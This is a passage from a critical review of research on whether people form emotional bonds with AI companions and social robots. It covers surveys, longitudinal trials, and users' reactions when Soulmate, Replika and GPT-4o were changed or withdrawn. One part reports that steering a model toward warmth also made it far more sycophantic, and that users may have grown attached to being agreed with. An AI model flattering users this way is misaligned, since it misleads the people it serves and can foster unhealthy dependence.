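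The students then rated how far they could imagine forming a social and emotional bond with Robo. Communication ability was the strongest predictor and emotional conveyance came second. Anthropomorphism and environmental responsiveness were not significant predictors. The model explained 62.8% of the variation in the imagined bond.

That figure is remarkably high for a robot none of the students had met, and the questionnaire probably accounts for much of it. Gaskin and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, but they apparently used the students' ratings of the robot, not the descriptions themselves, to predict the bond. A student who agreed with the communication statement that conversation with the robot "could be captivating" would find it hard to reject the bond statement "I would enjoy talking with Robo regularly".

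The finding about anthropomorphism is also narrow. The anthropomorphism scale measured whether students thought the robot had its own moods, intentions and personality, while the emotional conveyance scale measured whether they thought it had its own emotions. Both concern perceived human-likeness, so the study largely compared one part of it with another. Students who read about an emotional robot also found it more anthropomorphic (*p* = .030). Among students who rated the robot's emotions and conversation similarly, a human look and personality added nothing detectable to the prediction of emotional ties. This doesn't mean that a robot can seem thoroughly mechanical without weakening those ties.

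The ranking also depends on how large a contrast the study used for each feature. The contrast in communication ability was large, since one robot conversed and the other beeped, and the talking robot was also described as one its owners found engaging. If the study had compared a fluent robot with a slightly less fluent one, communication ability might have come last.

### Five groups of users

All these analyses produce one set of coefficients for everybody. *Self-Expansion Through AI* instead used latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar combinations of answers. It reanalysed data from 467 users, which Banks had used to develop the machine companionship scale. Three quarters of these users had named a general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT, as their companion.

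The analysis used five measures: the two dimensions of companionship, how much usefulness motivated people, how much they thought the AI could feel, and how close they felt to it. They rated closeness by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. The table omits the two companionship dimensions and adds satisfaction of the need for relatedness, which the study examined as an outcome. Scores run from 1 to 7.

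| Group | Share of users | Usefulness | Belief that AI can feel | Closeness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.95 | 3.94 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 6.23 | 3.36 | 4.58 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 5.21 | 3.43 | 3.38 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 5.40 | 1.69 | 2.28 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.56 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

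Usefulness and closeness mostly rise together. The people closest to their AI were also the most motivated by its usefulness, so the two don't seem to be rival reasons for having a companion. Relatedness also rises with closeness, consistent with the claim about need fulfilment, but loneliness does not. Loneliness was lowest in the intimate-bonded group (2.63) and highest in the objectified-utilitarian group (4.05). Group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% for relatedness.

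The groups in the middle of the table make it hard to rank the predictors in a single order. The neutral group felt closer to its AI than the disengaged group did and was much readier to believe that the AI could feel, but was slightly less motivated by usefulness. The intimate-casual group felt closer still and was more motivated by usefulness than the neutral group, but was about as likely to believe that the AI could feel. A regression on the whole sample would average over these differences, and its coefficients might not describe either comparison well.

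This is only suggestive, because the analysis did not estimate how strongly each predictor affects closeness within a group. It assumes that the measures are unrelated once a person's group is known. Choosing five groups was also a judgement, since one statistical criterion favoured six. *Self-Expansion Through AI* treats the five groups as points along a continuum, which makes a common explanation more plausible than the labels suggest.

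Banks and Li tested more directly whether a predictor's effect depends on the person, using four aspects of wellbeing. Among people who found their lives very meaningful, those who believed AI can think saw much more potential for an inspiring connection with it (a slope of .91). Among people who found little meaning in theirs, the slope was only .21. But the difference between the slopes was not significant (*p* = .12), and it was the largest of the eight differences tested in a study of 46 people. The idea that different people bond for different reasons is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

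*Self-Expansion Through AI* also concludes that deep companionship doesn't require people to see a mind in the AI, since no group's belief that it can feel passed the midpoint of the scale. But the study didn't measure whether people believed the AI could think and act, which is the other half of mind perception. The companion users surveyed by Hwang and colleagues gave their AI an average of 3.38 for the capacity to feel and 4.73 for the capacity to think and act, also on a scale from 1 to 7. Many people may bond with an AI that they believe can think and act but not feel.

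### When one person rates both cause and effect

In all these surveys the same person rates both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, usually in one sitting and on similar scales. Someone in a good mood may rate everything higher, while others agree readily with statements or try to keep their answers consistent. The result is shared-method bias, a correlation that comes partly from how researchers collected the answers. It probably explains why people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial who saw their word game as more human also reported that it affected their relationships more.

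The intimate-bonded group's answers may contain some of this bias. Its members, about 30 people, averaged 6.95 out of 7 both for usefulness and for how much the connection inspired or improved them. A few may have given every item the top rating, but most evidently read the questions, because they did not give the top rating when asked whether the AI could feel.

If the bias raised all correlations equally, the ranking of the predictors might survive. Overlapping wording is a bigger problem because it inflates the correlation for one predictor. In the invented survey, if need fulfilment really correlated .50 with bonding, just as human-likeness does, both coefficients would be .31. If the statements about needs resembled those about the bond, and this raised their correlation to .60, the coefficients would become .47 and .22. Need fulfilment would then look about twice as strong a predictor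 as human-likeness, solely because wording had added .10 to its correlation. Liu and colleagues warn that overlapping meaning can inflate associations even when the usual statistical checks find the scales distinct enough.

Measuring the outcome without relying on users' own ratings would help. Hwang and colleagues used chat records from 167 of their participants to confirm that they really had a companion. The same records could show how often users came back and how much they disclosed. Asking about the AI one week and the bond the next would also reduce the influence of mood and the wish to be consistent, but it wouldn't fix overlapping wording in the questions.

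### Who gets into the sample

Most of these studies recruited people who already had an AI companion, and such people are unusual. Shimabukuro (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 4% of Americans used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Only two of the passers-by who met Banks and Li's chatbot regularly used AI companions. The passers-by rated the chatbot's potential about two points lower than the 467 users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* rated that of their own companions, on closely related seven-point scales. Some of that gap must come from familiarity, since the passers-by had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, but some probably comes from differences between people who choose to have a companion and people who don't.

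Selection can weaken a predictor's correlation with bonding by reducing how much the predictor varies. Suppose human-likeness correlates .50 with bonding among everyone who tries a companion app, and people who find the app too mechanical delete it. If the remaining users' ratings of human-likeness are half as spread out, the correlation among them falls to about .28, assuming a straight-line relationship. Human-likeness would then look like a minor influence in a survey of current users, even though it determined who kept the app.

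Selection can also distort how the predictors relate to each other. If people keep the app only when it seems human or meets a need, anyone who stays despite finding it mechanical must have a need that it meets. Seeming human and meeting a need would then be more negatively correlated among remaining users than among everyone who tried the app, which would change both coefficients in a joint regression. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that unmet needs also influence who starts using AI for companionship. A survey of users will therefore include relatively few people with plenty of company, which makes it hard to tell how much need fulfilment matters.

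## Whether repeated rewarding interaction deepens the bond

If a bond with an AI companion comes from met needs, useful help and shared emotion, each good conversation should strengthen it. Surveys of people who already have a companion can't show how the bond developed. Several research teams have tested this by following people for weeks or months, and a few have randomly assigned people to more or less rewarding partners.

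### The reinforcement argument

People tend to repeat whatever has rewarded them. Wim's robot plays a short tune and congratulates him whenever he finishes a set of exercises. He enjoys this, so he starts the next session more willingly and spends more time with the robot.

Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021), in *Connect With Me*, expect time together to build the bond, partly because the sociologist Mark Granovetter described the strength of a tie between people as a combination of time, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and services exchanged. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, add that relationships with pets and objects also need repeated contact.

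The argument can fail in several ways. The tune may amuse Wim for a week and then bore him, a novelty effect. Or he may keep using the robot out of habit, without becoming attached to it. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, more people kept playing the word games than kept using Replika, though they presumably did not become attached to the games.

Wim may also come to want the sessions more while enjoying them less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek or continue it "wanting". The two usually occur together but can diverge, most severely in addiction. *Frictionless Love* (2026) applies the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six signs of behavioural addiction to AI companions. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their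 mood, must increase to have the same effect, is unpleasant to stop, causes conflict and returns after attempts to quit. A person can show all six signs without feeling affection, as a gambler can with a slot machine.

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to describe learning helps make the argument more precise. In a simple form, *V* is the reward that a person expects from a partner, *R* is the reward they get, and each meeting closes a fraction *α* of the gap between them:

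*V*(next) = *V* + *α*(*R* − *V*)

Suppose that every session is worth 10 to Wim, that he expects nothing at first and that *α* is 0.3. His expectation rises to 3 after one session, 5.1 after two and 6.6 after three, then continues towards 10. The increases shrink even though the sessions are equally good, so a tie that levels off doesn't prove that the partner has become dull. If Wim later tires of the tune and the sessions are worth only 7, he will still expect more than that for a while. Ordinary learning can therefore make someone look forward to a partner more than they enjoy it, but the gap closes as their expectations adjust, whereas in addiction it persists.

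The rule describes how rewarding Wim expects the robot to be, not how fond Wim is of it. Wim could learn exactly how rewarding the robot is, use it every day and still give it back without regret.

### When the novelty wears off

Early research on chatbots gave little reason to expect a deepening bond. In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Most participants were students, and they chatted every other day, according to an interview published by Tilburg University. After each conversation, they rated qualities such as intimacy, empathy, self-disclosure and Mitsuku's social attractiveness, and these ratings fell over the course of the study. Mitsuku used handwritten rules to choose its replies, and repeated conversations probably exposed the limits of those rules.

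Christoforakos and colleagues found a different pattern in August 2020, when 58 people used Replika for at least five minutes a day over two weeks. Average use fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, mostly in the first few days. Participants also rated their closeness to Replika daily on a seven-point scale of overlapping circles. Their average rating rose slightly, from 1.82 to 2.31, even as use fell, and hardly changed after the third day. The reported statistics imply that this comparison covered only 24 of the 58 participants.

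The intensity of conversations seemed to matter more than their length. How connected people felt to Replika after two weeks correlated .59 with the intensity of their conversations and .39 with the time they spent on them. But feeling connected may have led people to confide more and talk longer.

Large language models can discuss almost anything, which removes the most obvious cause of Mitsuku's decline. Kleinert et al. found that they can also create closeness in a first conversation. Variety may help a relationship continue. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 people through interviews over 12 weeks and found that their relationships with Replika formed gradually. Replika's ability to interact in many ways appeared to be an important reason.

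Novelty still fades with newer models, but slowly. Kirk and colleagues made a language model from 2024 warm and friendly and had people rate how engaging it was. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation on a scale from 0 to 100, or about three points over twenty conversations. A decline that small would hardly stop anyone from forming a bond, but it doesn't show that the bond keeps growing.

### Does more contact bring people closer?

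Hwang and colleagues followed up their survey of Replika and Character.AI users by asking some of them to talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot, called Study Bot, ran on GPT-4.1, had no particular personality and could draw on earlier conversations. Of the 110 people who completed the first session, 84 completed the fourth. Each week, participants rated Study Bot on the same scales they had used for their own companion. The table shows how many points lower they rated Study Bot than their companion, on a scale from 1 to 7.

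| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Perceived agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Relationship intensity | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal when unable to use it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Attachment to Study Bot and engagement both dropped in the second week, then climbed back to about where they had started. People disclosed deeper things by the end, but they never came close to treating Study Bot as irreplaceable, which is what the intensity scale measures.

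Hwang and colleagues conclude that as few as four conversations with a new companion, Study Bot, can give users the kind of companionship they have with their own AI. But users' attachment to Study Bot did not differ significantly from their attachment to their own companion even in the first week, when a relationship had had almost no time to develop. How they rated their own companion also predicted how they rated Study Bot on every measure. Users seem to have transferred their existing feelings about AI companions to Study Bot, rather than developed a bond with it through shared experience.

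The paper's forecast is also too optimistic. Hwang and colleagues fitted a parabola to each gap and projected that most gaps would close after another two to four conversations. But a rising parabola keeps rising, so within a month of the study's end, the attachment curve would put Study Bot almost three points above people's own companions, which is hardly credible. The study also had no comparison group, so the recovery after the second week could reflect who stayed in the study.

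The link between perceived agency and attachment found in the earlier survey appeared again every week, but only among answers from the same session, so it doesn't show what predicts a later change in attachment.

Two studies of robots also give little support to the idea that contact deepens a tie. Xu and colleagues had 66 people play a guessing game with Misty, a small robot with a childlike voice that acted happy when it guessed correctly and asked for comfort when it failed. When participants met Misty again a week later, their relationship with it had not become significantly stronger, and the researchers dropped the second session for later recruits. Two short games give a friendship little chance to develop, so this is weak evidence that contact makes no difference.

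*Robots as social companions?* (Sharan, Peter and colleagues, 2025) analysed five waves of a panel study of 400 children aged eight and nine, and tested whether seeing a social robot as a companion predicted a stronger sense of its social presence at the next wave. In a standard model, this held about half the time. Social presence generally did not predict later companionship.

Even the partial result may only reflect some children liking robots more than others in general. Sharan and colleagues also fitted a model that compares each child with their own usual level, and found no consistent relation between companionship and presence in either direction. Companionship and presence are not quite the same as reward and bonding, but if good experiences with a robot steadily built on one another, one would expect this kind of analysis to show it.

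In *Bonding with AI*, Hang Xu (2025) analysed 44,683 interactions between 8,631 users and AI companions over three months. Xu scored what users wrote for intimacy, passion and commitment, the three components of love in a well-known psychological theory. Users expressed more of all three as they interacted more with an AI, but the increases became smaller. They expressed more love to companions in relational roles, such as romantic partners, than to those in functional roles, such as service providers.

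The learning rule predicts this pattern when each conversation is equally rewarding, but the pattern could also arise without anyone's feelings changing. Suppose half the users always write messages that score 4 for intimacy and the other half always write messages that score 1. If everyone in the second half leaves after one conversation, the average rises from 2.5 to 4. This is a serious possibility because Xu also found that users who expressed more intimacy in their first interaction were more likely to continue. To rule it out, an analysis would have to compare each user's messages with their own earlier ones.

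Users can also express love they don't feel. Someone writing a romance with an AI character will declare passion because the story calls for it. The 8,631 users had 44,683 interactions, an average of only about five each, so the growth and the levelling off may both happen early for most people.

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closer to testing the whole reinforcement argument. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. The outcome nearest to a bond was emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot.

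People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. An engaging partner may therefore encourage people to return, although much of the difference between voice and text could be because talking aloud takes longer. The extra contact was less than two minutes a day, which may be why it made no significant difference to emotional dependence.

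People who chose to use ChatGPT more were more dependent on it at the end of the study, whichever version they had. This fits the reinforcement argument, but people who already depended on ChatGPT would also use it more. Dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence after the fourth, so much of the difference between people appeared early. Initial dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

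Some accounts of this trial claim more than it now supports. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, reported that voice made people less dependent than text did, and that personal conversation made them less dependent than open-ended conversation did. The revised version no longer reports either effect.

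### Varying how warm the partner is

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, manipulated the partner's behaviour much more strongly. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that contrasted a reply seeking a relationship with a reply avoiding one. They then added it to the activations at one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B:

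*h′* = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to behave differently.

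The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults in a trial in which they talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person kept the same dose throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

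The table compares the warm versions (positive doses) with the cold ones (negative doses) in the four-week trial. All differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, faster at higher doses |
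| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, faster at higher doses |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Kirk and colleagues assigned the doses at random, so these differences are good evidence that a warmer partner causes stronger ties. Usefulness doesn't explain the differences, since people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

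Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, as did people's ratings of how engaging the model was. This fits the idea that rewarding conversations create the tie. If attachment depended only on how many human-like cues the model gave, it should have been highest at the strongest dose. This isn't proof, because an AI that claims to have had a childhood may seem less human, and Kirk and colleagues themselves compare the result to the uncanny valley.

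Besides making the model warmer, the steering vector made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In separate tests, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants encountered. People may have grown attached to being agreed with. Agreement would still count as a reward, but designers would need to know that it was contributing to the attachment.

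Giving the model memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked talking to it, though it made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend. They did notice the memory, rating how well the model remembered them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. A shared history ought to tie someone to a particular partner, as it did for A36, but perhaps four weeks of short, paid conversations don't create a history that people would mind losing.

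### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues' main conclusion is that liking and wanting diverged. The warm versions became less engaging over the month, while people grew sadder at the end of conversations. The warm versions also improved people's mood by 2.5 points more per conversation than the cold versions did, but this benefit shrank too, and wellbeing did not detectably improve.

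Liking for the warm versions fell less than the narrowing gap in the table suggests. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, slightly more than ratings of the warm versions fell. So about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold chatbot and liking it more.

The rise in wanting may not mean that the bond deepened. Every Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, the conversations were due to resume on Monday. On the fourth, they were over for good, and Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove the increase. Participants may have been no more attached than before but had more to be sad about. An attachment theorist might fairly reply that the threat of separation reveals an attachment, but that would not show that the attachment had grown.

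Sadness rose 0.61 points a week faster for each additional unit of dose, even though everyone faced the same ending, so the final week can't explain the whole increase. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest (*p* = .045).

Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI after their last session. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. If the 44% refers to the month-long trial, then about 28% said goodbye after one session, so the share rose substantially but did not double. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed.

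People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm versions, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, which suggests that people dislike being snubbed at a farewell, even by a machine.

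The clearest sign of increased wanting is that people who had talked to warm versions of the AI were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. But the question was about AI companionship in general, so someone could say yes without caring whether they ever talked to the same AI again, and that general interest isn't yet an affective bond.

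Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting did not | 13.8% |
| Wanting rose, liking fell | 23.0% |

They describe the last group, 23% of participants, as showing signals of dependency formation. Some people would fall into this group even without a special process behind it. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two had changed independently, about 28% (.682 × .411) would have ended up in the group. The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they do with most pleasures.

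The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed wanting without liking. For warm versions combined with personal conversation, the figure was one in 11. A warm partner can therefore cause this pattern in some people, though most don't respond that way.

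Personal conversations had a similar effect on reliance. They were at first more engaging than policy conversations but lost that advantage over the month, while the gap in reliance between the two groups grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points and the gap in self-disclosure grew from 4.2 to 9.3. People kept confiding in the AI and wanting its help with problems even as the conversations became less engaging. This could be the start of an unhealthy habit, but people also confide more in a doctor or an old friend whose company is no longer exciting.

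Four weeks is too short to choose between these explanations. If people's expectations are slow to catch up with their enjoyment, wanting should start to fall in the second or third month. If wanting kept rising while liking fell, the comparison with addiction would be much stronger.

### Reward, repetition and time

The steering trial shows that a more appealing partner creates a stronger tie within about a week. It is much weaker evidence that repetition deepens the tie, because the researchers planned the same number of conversations for everyone in the four-week trial. To test repetition, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one, five or twenty conversations with equally appealing partners and measure the bond straight after the last one.

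Half of the participants assigned twenty conversations could talk to the same character every time, while the other half met a new one in each conversation. If the first group ended up fonder of their character than the second group was of the last one they met, repeated reward would have created a tie to a particular partner. Equal fondness in the two groups would mean that participants had only learned that chatbots in general are good company.

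Chandra and colleagues' five-week experiment comes closer to varying the amount of contact. People who used AI socially every day became more attached than people who used it as usual. But the social users also talked about different things, so their greater attachment may have come from the subject matter rather than the repetition.

Trials also make it hard to test the first step of the reinforcement argument, that rewarding conversations bring people back. Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing each week, so people had a reason to return whether or not they enjoyed the conversations. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only about a fifth of the Replika users were still chatting a month after researchers stopped asking them to. Testing this step would require letting participants decide whether to return.

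Beyond five weeks, the evidence comes from people who chose their own partner. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 331, or about three quarters, were still using chatbots. The share of the original group still using them could be anywhere from 28% to 91%, depending on how many of the 743 people who didn't reply had stopped.

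Even the people who continued may not have kept the same companion. Character.AI offers a vast number of characters, so someone who has happily used chatbots for a year could have spent that time with one character or fifty.

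## What people do when the partner is changed or taken away

Someone who has used fifty Character.AI characters and someone who has stayed with one may enjoy the app equally and rate it the same, but they would probably react differently if the company deleted a character. Ainsworth's criteria for a bond include distress at separation and a tie to one particular figure, but people who rate a partner while still using it can only imagine losing it. When a partner disappears or changes, people have to wait, protest, find a replacement or do without. The replacement they look for gives some idea of what they were attached to.

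Researchers can't ethically take away people's long-standing companions, so most of the evidence comes from cases where companies closed or changed their products.

### The closure of Soulmate

The AI companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. "My heart is broken," a user named Mike told Banks about his companion Anne, as quoted in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* A few users were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, where Banks works.

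Most of the 58 coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform. Futurism describes a user who interviewed his companion Sam before the shutdown and used the questions to build an imitation in another app. Another asked her companion, Allur, whether to recreate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she held her own mourning ritual the day before the app closed.

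Rebuilding a companion is some evidence of selectivity, since someone who only wanted company could have started with a new character. It also suggests that many users thought they could move the partner elsewhere. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that users tried to "reincarnate" a persona that seemed portable, but grieved an irrevocable death when they felt the companion belonged to one app.

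The study had no comparison group, such as people who had lost a favourite game, so it can't show whether losing a companion is unusually painful. Asking people about a "loss" may also encourage them to describe what happened as one.

### Replika before and after an update

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, tried to separate mourning from ordinary disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car had each ceased to exist. Participants first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that they would not use the mourning questions to express annoyance. They then rated whether they would mourn and whether life would have less meaning.

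On a 100-point scale, users expected about as much disappointment from losing Replika (74.9) as from losing their favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any of the other products or characters, and only a pet scored higher (74.8). This is consistent with Replika being more than a useful product to them. However, the participants came from Replika's official online communities, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

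On 3 February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after an order from the Italian data protection authority. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60.

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. Neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates therefore explains the reaction.

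It is harder to say how much of this was grief. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the user's Replika. Posts containing phrases associated with poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The feature had been part of a paid subscription, so users could have felt heartbroken, cheated or both. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

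In two experiments that removed the sexual element, users of various companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | Mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 users)** | |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 |
| Companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| Companion becomes cold, but users can restore the old version | 39.0 |
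| **Second experiment (302 users)** | |
| Companion stays the same | 13.9 |
| Companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Companion can talk to thousands of people at once and is in love with over 600 | 40.0 |

The second experiment is more useful for distinguishing a partner from a tool. Participants expected to mourn the original companion, even though they agreed that the new one, which was in love with hundreds of people, was technically more capable. People don't normally mourn a tool because it has improved. But the scenario may have made participants jealous, and people can be jealous without thinking that their partner has become someone else.

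The option to restore the old companion reduced mourning in the first experiment, but hoping for its return may not help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts about these losses in five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Strong anthropomorphism tended to appear alongside intense grief. This fits the theory of affective bonding, although grief may also lead people to describe a lost companion in more human terms.

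*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that users often described updates as damaging an established bond. In such posts they also commonly asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser rules on erotic content. Some of these users may have planned to take their companion with them, as Soulmate users did, but others were probably willing to leave it for a service that would do what the old one no longer did.

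### GPT-4o: a lost friend or a worse tool

OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Because people used GPT-4o for work as well as company, their complaints varied widely. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the old model was "like a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who complained that the new one "struggles with reasoning".

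Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o during nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for practical work and 6.3% did both. One user, whose companion Rui ran on GPT-4o, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A businessperson who had used the model as a creative partner called its sudden removal a huge blow to the business.

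A third complaint was that OpenAI had given users no choice. Posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. People can object to a forced change without feeling bereaved, so the size of the protest is a poor measure of how many had bonded with GPT-4o.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them by the reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o, with at most two reasons per post. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, the most common were:

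- trust and relational continuity (36.7%);
- the model's style and the quality of its replies (30.6%);
- users' rights (29.2%);
- the lack of an equivalent alternative (28.2%).

Only the first of these clearly indicates a bond. A novelist who liked GPT-4o's prose and a person who missed Rui could both say that no other model compared. Style is also part of a companion's personality, and 42% of the posts that praised style also mentioned trust or the relationship. Personalised support and shared history appeared in only 11.4% of the posts that gave reasons. That seems low if shared history ties people to a partner, but users presumably still had their old conversations in their accounts, so they had less reason to mention them.

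*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research into disrupted attachments to interpret the backlash as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But a reaction can be both. A user may correctly notice that a new model writes differently and grieve because of it, just as someone may grieve when they notice that a friend has become distant. Even if tests found the two models equally empathetic, users could still miss the one whose manner they knew.

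De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit reactions to the Replika update and to the change to GPT-5. Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health than ChatGPT users, and they more often described losing their companion's persona entirely. This difference would be expected if more ChatGPT users had lost a tool rather than a companion. On both services, signs of poor mental health and a longing for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. This suggests that the relationship mattered as well as the product, though people in distress may also be more likely to describe the chatbot as a partner.

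### Robots that people kept or repaired

Companies can't remove a robot from someone's living room the way they can withdraw an app. In 2021, twenty families in the Toronto area took part in a six-month study of Luka, a small robot they had bought to read picture books to their children. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of the families four years later, when the children were aged seven to ten and no longer needed help with picture books. Eighteen families still had the robot, and the other had given theirs to a cousin's child.

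Twelve of the 19 families described an emotional attachment to Luka. Lucas, aged nine, said it was "kind of like my little brother" and that he would be sad if it were gone. When another family let the battery run down, their nine-year-old son cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" A father admitted he was as attached as the children.

But families used Luka much less after the first year, and many had other reasons to keep it. Eleven valued it as a reminder of the child's early years or a family symbol, and 14 had worked it into household routines such as bedtime or a younger sibling's play. One parent said that discarding it would feel "like throwing away a gift". It is hard to tell how much the robot's social behaviour contributed to families keeping it without knowing how many keep other expensive toys for four years. Keepsakes such as baby shoes can also be irreplaceable, so a family might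 refuse to swap Luka for a new one without seeing it as a companion.

Khan and Blagrove cite the owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as stronger evidence of selectivity. When Sony ended support in 2014, some owners paid other companies to repair their own dogs instead of upgrading to newer models. Paying for repairs is more convincing evidence than saying a robot is irreplaceable. However, Sony had stopped making AIBOs in 2006 and didn't sell a new model until 2018, so for several years the choice was between repairing the old AIBO and having no working AIBO.

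According to research that Khan and Blagrove cite, some bomb-disposal operators declined a functionally identical replacement robot and wanted their own repaired. They also gave their robots names and personalities, although as professionals they had no obvious reason to humanise their equipment. Their preference could still be practical, since an operator whose life depends on a robot may prefer the one whose quirks they know. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether operators still wanted their old robot after learning to handle the new one equally well.

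### The substitution test

Khan and Blagrove propose an experiment to separate the effect of the machine itself from the effect of its memory of interactions with the person. Each person would meet up to four versions of the partner: the original with or without that memory, and an identical duplicate with or without a copy of it.

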